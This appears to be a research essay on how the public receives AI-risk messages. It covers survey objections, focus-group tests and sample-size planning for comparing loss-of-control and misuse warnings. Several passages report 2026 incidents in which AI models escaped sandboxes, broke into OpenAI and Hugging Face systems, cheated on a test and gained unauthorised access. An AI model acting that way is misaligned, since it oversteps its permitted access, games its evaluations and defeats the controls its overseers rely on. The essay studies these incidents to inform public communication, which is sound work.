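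| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed | Type of objection |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | About priorities, not belief |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | It cannot happen, or not on that scale |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | It is far off |
| People will stay in control of AI | 8.8% | It cannot happen |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | Varied |
| AI is not intelligent, sentient or autonomous enough to do harm | 5.0% | Mostly that it cannot happen |
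| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | Mostly that it cannot happen |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% | It cannot happen |

The 2.9% who mentioned science fiction were about ten people, or less than 1% of everyone in the survey. One thought that those who worry about AI "watch a little too many sci fi movies". Another pointed out that something isn't necessarily likely to happen just because it is popular in fiction. Because so few people mentioned it, the true share among similar objectors could be from about 1% to 5%.

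The count probably misses some people who had films in mind, because the researchers went by what respondents explicitly wrote. Their examples of people who think humans will stay in control include one who called the risk "really far-fetched" and another who dismissed "catastrophic fairy tales". Neither mentioned a film, but both reactions are close to what campaigners fear if they sound like science fiction.

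A broader count, which includes every reason that amounts to "it cannot happen", comes to at most about 41% of the people who disagreed, or 13% of the whole sample. The true shares are lower if anyone was counted under more than one theme. People who agreed with the statement may have had doubts too, but Rethink Priorities did not sort their answers.

About 74 people, or 7% of the sample, said AI was not yet a threat. One of them couldn't get Apple's Siri to take down text messages reliably and concluded that the danger was not close. Many saw no need to worry because AI was weak at the time, but didn't say why it would stay weak or why preparations could wait. Trippenbach and colleagues would expect this mistake from people who underestimate exponential growth.

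Even a danger forecast within a few years may seem remote. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 forum post by a technology entrepreneur, argues that people tend to act on harms that are specific, local, immediate and possible to fight, and that a hypothetical superintelligence in 2030 is none of these. On that view, predicting an earlier date would not help much unless people could also see something to do about it.

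The most common objection was that other problems matter more. Someone who thinks so could still believe that AI might escape human control and want laws to prevent it. The statement put AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and many respondents objected to the comparison. Others named climate change as a more important problem. A message that explained the danger without ranking it might not have provoked this objection.

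The statement named no cause, so the survey measured reactions to the word "extinction" more than reactions to the loss-of-control argument. Some respondents clearly pictured a machine acting on its own, such as the one who didn't see why people couldn't just shut off a dangerous computer. But at most 14% of those who disagreed objected that people will stay in control or that AI is incapable of harm.

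David Moss, who wrote up the results, warned that people may not know their true reasons and may invent plausible ones afterwards. The sample was also unrepresentative, with a median age of 30 among those who disagreed. The survey is from 2023, when the AI most people had tried was a chatbot that answered questions. At that time, there was no prominent counterexample to the claim that AI would only do what people programmed it to do.

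### The Hugging Face incident

By July 2026, people making the loss-of-control argument could cite a real incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company was testing its models' hacking abilities when the models got around the controls that kept them off the internet. They broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI called this a "warning shot" and wrote that highly capable AI agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

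*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), published in TIME, reports that the models that attacked Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a test. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose software was responsible. The immediate consequences were limited, but observers described the incident as the first real case of the loss of control that researchers had long worried about.

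There were other incidents that year. The day before OpenAI admitted responsibility, it revealed that it had shut down another model that had escaped its sandbox inside the company. In April, Anthropic disclosed that its model Mythos had gained unauthorised access during internal use. Anthropic found out when the model emailed one of its researchers, who was eating lunch in a park. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been "happening for a while".

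These cases are strong evidence against the idea that AI does only what people tell it to do. They are weaker evidence against the idea that people could always stop it, because OpenAI did stop its agents, though Booth reports that the agents seem to have operated for an extended period first. The cases also don't show that AI could overpower humanity. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests models for deception, connected them to that possibility by asking what to expect from much more powerful models if developers can't contain this one.

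A sceptic can also blame OpenAI, which ran the models with reduced safeguards. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to audit the safety of high-risk systems such as those in nuclear plants, told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure" and that OpenAI had never truly sealed this one off. People who hear the story that way may want stricter security at AI companies without becoming more afraid of AI itself.

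Journalists described the incident in the language of films. Many used the word "rogue", including Fatimah (2026) in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. But Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, "It's not gone rogue." In his view, the agent did what OpenAI had asked, but by cheating.

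Woodward objects to the suggestion of rebellion or malice, and the loss-of-control argument doesn't depend on either. A system that breaks into another company to do well on a test, when its makers didn't want it to, is a clear example of misalignment. Calling it "rogue" may make it sound unnecessarily like a film. Describing it as a machine that cheated on a test is less dramatic but perhaps easier to believe.

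### Telling focus groups about the incident

Engagious, a commercial firm that tests messages for clients, tried the story in online dial tests with liberals and conservatives. The script for the first round, on July 28 and 29, 2026, argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

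The choice of messenger may have been part of the problem. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) collected spoken answers to questions about AI from 1,087 US adults that spring. One question quoted Musk's claim that AI is an existential risk and asked whether they trusted him to manage it. The warning made an impression on many of them, but most did not trust Musk to manage the risk, and several brought up the contradiction of warning about AI while building it. This distrust doesn't fully explain the conservatives' reaction, because people can doubt that an executive will handle a danger well and still believe the danger is real. But the answers do suggest that people's doubts about an executive affect how they receive the warning.

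For the second round, on August 13 and 20, Engagious replaced the executives with a simple account of the incident at Hugging Face. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Future catastrophes that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible, and many participants were horrified. Most had not heard of the incident, so news coverage had probably not already changed their minds. This also shows how little of a major AI story may reach the public.

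The participants then brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Maximum Overdrive*, *Mission: Impossible*, *I, Robot*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. They also expressed less disbelief, which suggests that they weren't using the films to dismiss the danger. But the August script had acknowledged that the risk sounded like "science fiction" and "Hollywood", and Engagious thinks this may be why people mentioned so many films. Admitting the resemblance may also have made people less inclined to raise it as an objection.

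The tests can't show which change to the script made the difference. Between the rounds, Engagious removed the executives, added the incident, acknowledged the resemblance to fiction, and replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with a claim that it is dehumanizing. Conservatives might have responded better in August only because they were no longer being asked to trust Sam Altman. To separate the effects of just the first three changes, a researcher would need to randomly assign people to eight versions of the script, one for each combination. Engagious instead compared small groups that met in July with others that met in August.

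Its report omits the number of participants, the size of the "sizable" effect and the source of funding. The script also contained both arguments, so even a reliable improvement would not show that loss of control had become more persuasive than misuse. The tests are best read as a promising idea for a larger experiment.

Real examples don't always cause alarm, either. When Slingshot Strategies asked about AI in war in general, most responses were negative. When it described how the US military had used AI to identify more than 2,000 targets in Iran, the most common response was support. In this example the AI did what its users wanted, unlike in the Hugging Face account.

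Disbelief in catastrophe may also affect support for regulation less than it affects perceived risk. Participants in the July groups supported all six policies Engagious presented, such as government testing and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. After hearing about present and future dangers, conservatives grudgingly accepted regulation, although they preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government would enforce them competently.

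### Is misuse easier to believe?

The July groups seem to have found misuse implausible as well. The future problems in Engagious's August script were people causing catastrophic harm with AI, people using AI to gain control over others, and AI threatening humans by itself. Engagious says that in July it failed to make catastrophic risks in general plausible, and it doesn't report that participants made an exception for misuse.

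The Hugging Face story then appears to have made all of these dangers more believable, although no terrorist or criminal was involved, perhaps because it showed what AI can do as well as what it might do unasked. A model that can break into a company on its own could presumably do the same for a criminal. An example of loss of control may therefore also be good evidence for the misuse argument, at least for listeners who doubt that AI is capable enough to be dangerous.

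Engagious also tested a script for the other side, which predicted enormous improvements in health, lifespans, food production and the economy. Participants didn't believe many of its claims either. Some of their resistance to warnings of catastrophe may have come from a general distrust of anyone who says AI will transform the world.

Other evidence suggests that ordinary misuse is easier to believe than rogue AI. One person who rejected the 2023 statement told Rethink Priorities that governments using AI on their own people were a much greater danger than a rogue AI. Another called AI a tool that people could use for harm. In the dial tests, conservatives worried more than liberals that China would get advanced chips and use them against the United States. In Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), which covers polling of more than 10,000 Americans, the main reasons people gave in their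 own words for thinking AI unsafe were malicious use, inaccurate information, and too little control and regulation.

None of these people was talking about a bioweapon. It is easy to believe that a government will spy on its citizens, but the plague in the standard misuse argument is less familiar, and it also appears in fiction. In *12 Monkeys*, a laboratory assistant releases a virus that kills most of humanity. A respondent who said that an AI-designed pandemic sounds like a film could mean any of the same three things.

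The nerve agent story in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* showed that a frightening misuse story can be persuasive. An opinion piece in Common Dreams warns of both a biological attack and superintelligence, but argues against dismissing the danger as science fiction only when discussing superintelligence. The writer seems to expect readers to raise that objection only to loss of control, which may be a sensible guess but isn't evidence from readers themselves.

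When people name their own worries about AI, they mention loss of control more often than malicious use. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports a June 2025 survey of 5,023 US adults. According to a summary by New Space Economy (2025), 57% rated AI's risks to society as high or very high. When asked for their main reason, 17% of this group mentioned losing control of the technology and 11% mentioned malicious uses such as scams and hacking, or about 10% and 6% of all adults.

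This seems to contradict the Quinnipiac poll, in which people chose human misuse over autonomous agents by 52% to 33%, but the two surveys asked different questions. Pew's respondents had to think of a danger themselves, and only those who already rated the risks as high explained why. "Control" could also mean something quite different from an AI agent that acts on its own.

### What people mean by "losing control"

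One man in the Pew survey wrote that society "will be too slow to regulate and control AI". Pew Research Center used his answer to illustrate concern about people's ability to control the technology, but he was worried about slow institutions and didn't mention machines resisting people. The 17% therefore doesn't measure how many people believe the loss-of-control argument.

Campaigners disagree about how common his interpretation is. *Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk*, a 2026 post by a volunteer for Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York, reports that voters readily accepted the phrase "we could lose control over it". The volunteer had canvassed for about 160 hours for various campaigns since 2020 and had never seen an issue get such a response. About 90% of the voters stayed for the full conversation about AI.

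One reader replied that by "loss of control" these voters probably meant that ordinary people can't influence how large companies, governments and employers use AI. The reader thought most hostility to AI was about this. The reader compared the volunteer to a UFO enthusiast who is pleased to learn that astronomers worry about "the UFO problem", when the astronomers only mean that too many people believe in UFOs.

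Someone else in the discussion had heard the opposite. The people they talked to mostly asked whether AI would take their job and whether it would take over the world or become Skynet, the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. Those people took the question about jobs more seriously, but they had evidently thought of a takeover. Both readers offered only personal experience, and a voter who chats politely with a canvasser in Manhattan doesn't necessarily accept what the canvasser says.

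Some evidence supports each interpretation. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes the journalist Brian Merchant on the appeal of a story in which billionaire AI executives are uniquely powerful and almost unaccountable. A person who believes that story could sincerely say that the public has lost control of AI even though the machines do exactly what their owners want. But a few people told Slingshot Strategies, unprompted, that even the builders of AI don't seem to feel in control of it. In the CBS News poll that September, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. That poll followed a summer of news about escaped agents, so the phrase may by then have suggested machines more strongly than it did when the volunteer was canvassing.

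The Hugging Face incident fits both meanings, since a company failed to contain its product and then decided for itself whether to tell the public. Booth explains that California's SB 53 and a similar New York law require companies to report only incidents that risk catastrophic harm. Bores, who sponsored the New York law as a state legislator, complained that OpenAI should not have had a choice about disclosing the break-in. The people in the August focus groups who were horrified by the story may have been afraid of the AI, angry with OpenAI, or both.

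The volunteer didn't mind the ambiguity and thought political allies don't need to share the same fear, just as UFO enthusiasts and astronomers can agree that they want better telescopes. This approach may help win an election, because a rule requiring companies to report escaped AI systems would appeal to people with either worry. But people who fear unaccountable companies might be satisfied with fines and public oversight, and see no reason to delay a more powerful model that its makers can't reliably control.

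When 84% of likely voters told the AI Policy Institute that Congress should address the risk of losing control of AI, some may have been thinking of escaped machines and others of unaccountable executives. A pollster could test this by asking a random half of respondents about AI systems that act against people's wishes and nobody can switch off, and the other half about companies that decide how AI will change people's lives without giving them a say. If agreement were much lower in the first group, the 84% figure would overstate how many people accept the loss-of-control argument.

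## Is it the cause of the danger that makes the difference, or something else in the messages?

The existing tests cannot show whether the cause makes the difference, because their loss-of-control and misuse messages also differed in how many people would die, whether anyone meant harm and what evidence they offered. Research on persuasion suggests that any of these could matter as much as the cause. Many tests also used only one text for each argument, so a weak argument could have won because its text was well written. Researchers could run a much better test with a few dozen matched texts and several thousand participants.

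### Death tolls, examples and sources

Suppose four messages raise support for an AI law by the following amounts. The figures are invented.

| Who causes the disaster | 50 million deaths | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI itself | 4 points | 7 points |
| People using AI | 6 points | 9 points |

Misuse beats loss of control by two points at either death toll. But messages about rogue AI often warn of extinction, while messages about terrorists tend to involve fewer deaths. A researcher who tested one of each would find 7 points for loss of control and 6 for misuse, and conclude that loss of control is more persuasive. The difference in severity could also favor misuse, if extinction sounds so far-fetched that people dismiss the message. That may have happened in the MaxDiff test, where existential risk came last.

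*Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reanalysed 1,149 studies that compared two versions of a persuasive message. The table shows some of its results, converted from correlations into standard deviations. The last column gives the range in which a new study's result would probably fall.

| Change to the message | Average gain in persuasiveness | Likely range in a new study |
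|---|---|---|
| More severe threat | 0.23 | −0.21 to 0.69 |
| More vivid wording | 0.30 | −0.34 to 0.98 |
| Identifiable victim | 0.10 | −0.35 to 0.57 |
| Named source for the information | 0.14 | −0.23 to 0.52 |
| More effective remedy | 0.40 | −0.30 to 1.16 |

Every range includes negative numbers, so a change that usually helps can also backfire. The averages may be too high, because studies that find large effects are more likely to be published. They also look large compared with the estimate in *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response* (Tappin and Hewitt, 2024) that reading a public health message moves attitudes by about 0.10 standard deviations compared with not reading it. But even gains a quarter the size of those in the table could easily hide a small difference between loss of control and misuse, or be mistaken for one.

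A concrete example could make either argument more persuasive. Before July 2026, a writer could illustrate misuse with familiar crimes but had no prominent case of an escaped AI to illustrate loss of control. For some audiences, the Hugging Face incident shifted this advantage to the loss-of-control argument. If a loss-of-control text describes that incident and a misuse text describes a hypothetical plague, the comparison is partly between a real event and an imagined one.

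Concrete details can also distract people from the policy. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes an AI tool that made distant risks feel closer by helping people imagine how a policy would affect their own lives. But some participants focused on their own predicament instead of the policy at issue, science funding. A moving story about one victim of a rogue AI system could also make readers more worried without convincing them that a regulator would help.

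The source of a message matters partly because different people usually make each argument. Loss-of-control messages often quote the heads of AI companies, whom many people distrust, while misuse messages can quote a virologist or a former general. In research on medicinal cannabis, *Influences of study design on the effectiveness of consensus messaging* adds to evidence that citing what experts think persuades people more than stating that substantial evidence exists. A message stating that "most virologists are worried" might therefore be more persuasive than one describing an experiment on misaligned AI, even if readers find both dangers equally believable.

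The messages may also differ in whether they mention a remedy, which is easy to overlook. If only the misuse text mentions one, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA, and that text raises support for regulation more than the other does, readers may have been responding to the prospect of a solution.

### A villain with a motive

Most misuse messages have a villain, and people tend to see deliberate harm as worse than accidental harm even when the damage is identical. The psychologists Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske showed this in experiments described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm*. Participants read about a town with a water shortage, saw the costs flash by one at a time, and estimated the total. Those who thought a drought had caused the shortage were accurate to within about $100. Those who thought a man had diverted the water on purpose overestimated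 the total by about $2,200, and a financial reward for accuracy didn't remove the bias.

Legal training doesn't remove it either. In *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases*, judges, attorneys and people without legal training all rated intentional harms as more severe than accidental ones, although the researchers had made the range of harms equivalent. The judges and attorneys differed from the others mainly by being more lenient about accidents. The review *Partisan Animosity as Blame* (2026) reports that people in different cultures blame intentional wrongs more than unintentional ones, even when the unintentional ones have severe consequences.

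These results suggest that a terrorist's plague would seem worse than an equally deadly accident, but they don't show that it would seem more likely. Ames and Fiske's participants judged harm that had already happened, while people surveyed about AI usually judge harm that might happen. Someone could find a deliberate attack more horrifying and still think an accident more likely.

It is unclear whether people judge harm by other people more harshly than harm by machines. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes two studies of car crashes with opposite results. In one, people held a self-driving car less responsible than a human driver for an equally severe accident. In the other, people judged an automated car's crash more harshly than a human driver's and thought its victims deserved more compensation.

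The answer can even depend on the wording of the question. In *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, participants rated the same decision as less moral when an AI made it than when a human did (an average of 53 versus 62). But their ratings of how wrong or how permissible the decision was did not differ significantly.

A loss-of-control message can also have a villain. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found that people who perceived a humanlike mind in an AI system were more likely to blame it for wrongdoing. Two descriptions of misalignment may therefore provoke different reactions. "The AI decided that humans were in its way" may provoke something like the anger people feel towards a terrorist, while "the AI pursued a badly specified goal" may sound like an industrial accident.

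A villain may be one of the misuse argument's advantages, and a campaigner has no reason to remove it. But it is a confound for a researcher who wants to know whether people fear other people more than machines. The researcher would have to compare a malicious person with an AI system that seems equally malicious, or a careless person with an AI system that kills people as a side effect.

### The question and the date

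The question used to measure persuasion can itself favour one message. AI Impacts asked about extinction or disempowerment in its polls, which suits warnings about loss of control. A question about "attacks using AI" would suit warnings about misuse. Asking people how much they like a message creates a different problem, since *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* notes that thinking better of a message doesn't necessarily mean changing one's attitude.

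Asking people who is responsible could reveal an effect that a general question would miss. Hou and colleagues had participants rank three parties by their responsibility for harm from AI, before and after reading. A misuse message might make people more worried while shifting blame from AI companies to criminals. Support for tougher criminal sentences might then rise more than support for rules on companies.

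The date matters because the news can strengthen or weaken a message. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* reports that, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a message about reciprocity made Americans more willing to take precautions. In a nearly identical test about two weeks later, the same message had no significant effect. The researchers thought that the first result might have been a false positive, or that people had since made up their minds about the pandemic.

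A test of the misuse message in March 2026 and a test of the loss-of-control message in August would also be hard to compare, because AI agents broke into Hugging Face in between. Randomly assigning people to one of the messages within the same few days makes the comparison fair. A different message could still win if the test were repeated after an AI-assisted attack dominated the news.

### Why one text per argument isn't enough

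Suppose a researcher removed all these differences, wrote one text about rogue AI and one about terrorists, and showed each to 50,000 people. The study would measure precisely which text was more persuasive, but it would provide little evidence about which argument was, because another writer's texts might have produced the opposite result.

*Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (Wells and Windschitl, 1999) argues that an experiment that uses only one example of each category effectively has a sample size of one, however many people take part. One example is a set of studies that disagreed about whether jurors find children more or less credible than adults. Most of them had filmed one child and one adult reading the same testimony. Wells and two other colleagues instead filmed 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults, and found that credibility varied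 much more within each age group than between them. A randomly chosen eight-year-old had about a 50% chance of being more credible than a randomly chosen adult. Most of the earlier studies had therefore only tested whether one particular child was more believable than one particular adult.

The flaw is easy to miss. Wells and Windschitl emailed psychology students and faculty a description of a fictional study in which passers-by gave directions to a man more often than to a woman. Some read about "the male accomplice", while others read about Frank Miller, a name that made it clearer that only one man took part. Both students and faculty tended to overlook the problem unless the description made it rather obvious. A researcher who writes a single paragraph about anthrax and calls it "the misuse message" can make the same mistake.

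Testing messages on more people doesn't by itself show whether the argument or the wording made the difference. In *Evaluating Theory-Driven Messaging to Overcome the Barriers to Meditation*, researchers sent messages to 1.33 million Spotify users, each about a different reason people give for not meditating. Some messages did clearly better than others. But the messages also differed in length and reading difficulty, and each reason had only one wording, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the reason from the effect of the wording.

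Political advertising offers the best evidence on how much messages vary. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 617 advertisements that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people in 2018 and 2020. Several of the researchers worked for Swayable, the company that ran the tests, but they analysed its complete archive, so campaigns could not withhold unfavourable results.

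The average advertisement moved voting intentions by 2.3 percentage points in the 2018 races, 1.2 points in the 2020 races below the presidency and 0.8 points in the presidential race. After excluding the variation that comes from testing a limited number of people, the effects had standard deviations of 1.4, 0.5 and 0.3 points, respectively. The 1.4 is the corrected figure from *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*. Advertisements were therefore commonly 50% more or less effective than average.

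Hewitt and colleagues also tested whether features such as a negative tone, an appeal to emotion or an ordinary person as the speaker could predict which advertisements were most persuasive. They made 39 comparisons, each across all three sets of races, or across two for features recorded only in 2020. Only one comparison showed a significant effect in the same direction in every set it covered. In both sets of 2020 races, pushier advertisements did more to improve opinions of a candidate, though not voting intentions. Together, the main features explained up to 39% of the variation in effects on voting intentions in one set of races and none in another.

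Blumenau and Lauderdale's *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric* tested many British policy arguments of each rhetorical type and similarly found only modest average differences between types. Swayable's *Six insights for building winning campaigns in 2026* warns that an issue's average score mostly reflects the quality of the messages that campaigns happened to test. The best advertisements on every issue were persuasive. Swayable sells message tests, so it has an interest in saying that campaigns can't guess which messages will work best, but its advice fits the archive.

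Guesses still have some value. *Politicizing mask-wearing* reports that 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople forecast the effects of seven messages, and that their forecasts correlated with the actual results, although every group overestimated the effects. An experienced campaigner's view that misuse works better is therefore evidence, though weak.

Texts about AI risk probably vary in persuasiveness too. Tappin and Hewitt's best guess for public health messages is that the standard deviation of true effects is 40% of the average effect, or 0.04 standard deviations of attitude. Suppose warnings about AI vary as much, and misuse texts are more persuasive by 0.03 standard deviations on average. A randomly chosen loss-of-control text would still be more persuasive than a randomly chosen misuse text about 30% of the time. Averaging ten texts for each argument would reduce the chance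 of ranking the arguments wrongly to about 5%, not counting any error from the sample of people.

### A test that isolates the cause

A cleaner test would cross two causes, AI itself and people using AI, with two levels of severity, 50 million deaths and extinction. That makes four kinds of message. Here is a matched pair at the lower death toll, with 73 words in each text:

- *Loss of control:* "AI companies are building systems that can carry out complex projects without help. Within ten years, an AI system acting on its own could design a deadly virus and get a laboratory to make it. The system would be trying to remove people who stood in the way of its goals. The company that built the AI would find out too late to stop the attack. The virus could kill 50 million people."

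- *Misuse:* "AI companies are building systems that can carry out complex projects without help. Within ten years, a terrorist group using an AI system could design a deadly virus and get a laboratory to make it. The group would be trying to remove people who stood in the way of its goals. The company that built the AI would find out too late to stop the attack. The virus could kill 50 million people."

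The researcher would make the extinction versions by changing only the last sentence, to "The virus could kill everyone on Earth." The weapon, timescale, motive and failure to prevent the attack would stay the same, and neither text would quote anyone or offer a remedy.

The two texts aren't perfectly matched. The word "terrorist" reminds readers of real attacks, and no word for an AI system has that association. Some readers may also find the AI's motive in the loss-of-control text too much like a film. Fixing either problem could create another difference, which is a good reason to write several pairs with different weaknesses.

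With ten scenarios, the researcher would have 40 texts. Some scenarios could involve armed drones or nuclear weapons instead of a virus. In half the scenarios, nobody would intend the deaths. An AI system would release a virus while pursuing a harmless goal, or scientists using AI would release it by accident. If the misuse texts were more persuasive, these versions would show whether that was because people were involved or because those people meant harm. A chatbot could draft the texts cheaply, and *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* shows that such messages can change attitudes, but people would still have to check that each pair matched.

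Chance would send each participant to one of the texts or to a control group, which would read something equally long and irrelevant. Everyone would then answer the same questions in the same week:

- How likely is AI to contribute to a disaster that kills at least 50 million people, whatever the cause?
- How likely is such a disaster if an AI system acts on its own, and how likely if people use AI to cause it?
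- Do you support independent safety tests, a pause in AI development, and compulsory screening of DNA orders?
- Would you like to sign this petition?

Methodologists disagree about how to choose the texts. *The Search for Reliable Generalizations About Messages* argues for testing several messages of each type and treating them statistically as a random sample, as pollsters treat the people they survey. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* adds that researchers often need more texts, not just more people, to detect an effect reliably.

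Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, thinks this aim is mistaken because nobody really draws texts at random. He would instead choose texts to rule out rival explanations, and thinks five to ten can be more than enough in many situations. *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined*, which he wrote with two colleagues, proposes a systematic procedure for choosing them, so that a researcher's habits don't introduce the same confound into every text.

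Simonsohn also wants researchers to publish the result for each pair. He reanalysed a study of 20 pairs of stories about secret misdeeds, each pairing an intentional misdeed with an unintentional one. On average, people thought it more acceptable to reveal the intentional ones, but only 11 pairs showed a significant effect. The largest effect came from a story about a man who cut himself, and readers may have wanted to get him help rather than punish him. In a test of AI warnings, a single pair about nuclear weapons could inflate the average in the same way.

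His approach suits the question of whether the cause of the danger matters. A campaign instead needs to know whether its best rogue AI message beats its best misuse message, so it should let the texts differ in whatever ways make them persuasive. The winning message would be useful even if nobody knew why it had won.

### How many people would it take?

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is:

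n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² = 15.68 ÷ d²

Here d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance. Detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 1,570 people per group. Detecting a difference of 0.05 takes four times as many, about 6,270 per group.

For a yes-or-no question, telling 80% support from 83% requires (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.83 × 0.17) ÷ 0.03², or about 2,620 people per group. Support for AI rules is already so high that three points may be the largest difference a researcher can hope to find.

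Those numbers are enough for a conclusion about the particular texts in the test. A conclusion about the arguments in general must also allow for variation between texts. If k is the number of texts per argument and true effects have a standard deviation of 0.04, as in Tappin and Hewitt's best guess, the formula becomes:

n = 1 ÷ (d² ÷ 15.68 − 0.04² ÷ k)

| Texts per argument | People per argument to detect 0.1 | People per argument to detect 0.05 |
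|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | No number is enough | No number is enough |
| 5 | 3,150 | No number is enough |
| 10 | 2,100 | No number is enough |
| 20 | 1,800 | 12,600 |
| 40 | 1,670 | 8,400 |

"No number is enough" means that chance differences between the texts the researcher wrote would leave too much uncertainty, however many people took part. These figures assume unrelated texts. In matched pairs, a gripping scenario helps both arguments, so much of the variation cancels out when they are compared. If the effects of the two texts in a pair had a correlation of 0.5, five pairs would give as precise a comparison as ten unrelated texts for each argument.

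The true variation could also be greater. Tappin and Hewitt's most optimistic assumptions about the benefits of testing messages imply a standard deviation of 0.12. With that much variation, detecting a difference of 0.1 would take at least 23 unrelated texts per argument.

A reasonable plan would use ten scenarios and 6,300 people, with 2,100 assigned to each of the two causes and 2,100 to a control group. For each cause, half the readers would see a version with 50 million deaths and half would see one with extinction, so the study could also test severity without recruiting more people. At the $0.75 per respondent that Tappin and Hewitt assume, recruitment would cost about $4,700, although a longer survey would cost more.

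This plan could detect a difference of 0.1 between the causes, averaged over both death tolls. It would be much less able to show that misuse is more persuasive than loss of control at 50 million deaths but less persuasive at extinction. Detecting a 0.1 change in that difference from one death toll to the other takes about four times as many people as detecting an average difference of 0.1. Results for single pairs would also be imprecise, because with 210 readers per cause in each scenario, the margin of error on a pair's difference would be about 0.19 standard deviations. Only a very unusual pair would stand out.

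Another team might still get a different answer with a different design. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* describes projects in which researchers tested the same hypothesis with 12 or more designs on people from the same population. The standard deviation of the true effects across designs ranged from 0.14 to 0.78. The hypotheses concerned subjects such as moral judgement and negotiation, so these figures may not apply to AI warnings, but even the smallest is larger than the difference of 0.1 that this plan could detect.

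### Would the same argument get people to act?

The argument that changes the most minds may not be the one that gets the most signatures. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 14,779 British adults. Participants talked for about seven minutes with an AI model, which tried to persuade them to sign one of eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website. The control group talked with an AI model about something non-political.

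The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the versions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on attitudes and the effect on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second.

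Of the strategies, giving people information about the issue changed attitudes the most but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a combination of all the strategies. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the rise in signing came mainly from people who already supported it.

The correlations are imprecise because they rest on few data points. With only eight strategies, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, and with 15 combinations, 0.05 is compatible with about −0.5 to 0.5. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore found no evidence that the effects are correlated, but they can't rule it out. They also paid people to have a conversation, and a short text on rogue AI might work differently.

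O'Keefe and Hoeken seem to disagree, since they treat attitudes, intentions and behaviour as interchangeable on the grounds that message changes have equal average effects on all of them. But the averages could be equal even if different messages worked best for different outcomes. If one message were better by 0.1 for attitudes and another by 0.1 for behaviour, the average advantage would be the same size for both outcomes.

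This matters for AI because most Americans already support some regulation. If they behave like Hackenburg and colleagues' participants, a warning could prompt many of them to sign a petition while barely changing poll results. A test of the two arguments therefore needs a real petition as well as questions about attitudes, and must record who supported regulation beforehand. Detecting a difference between signing rates of 25% and 28% would take about 3,390 people per argument, without allowing for variation between texts.
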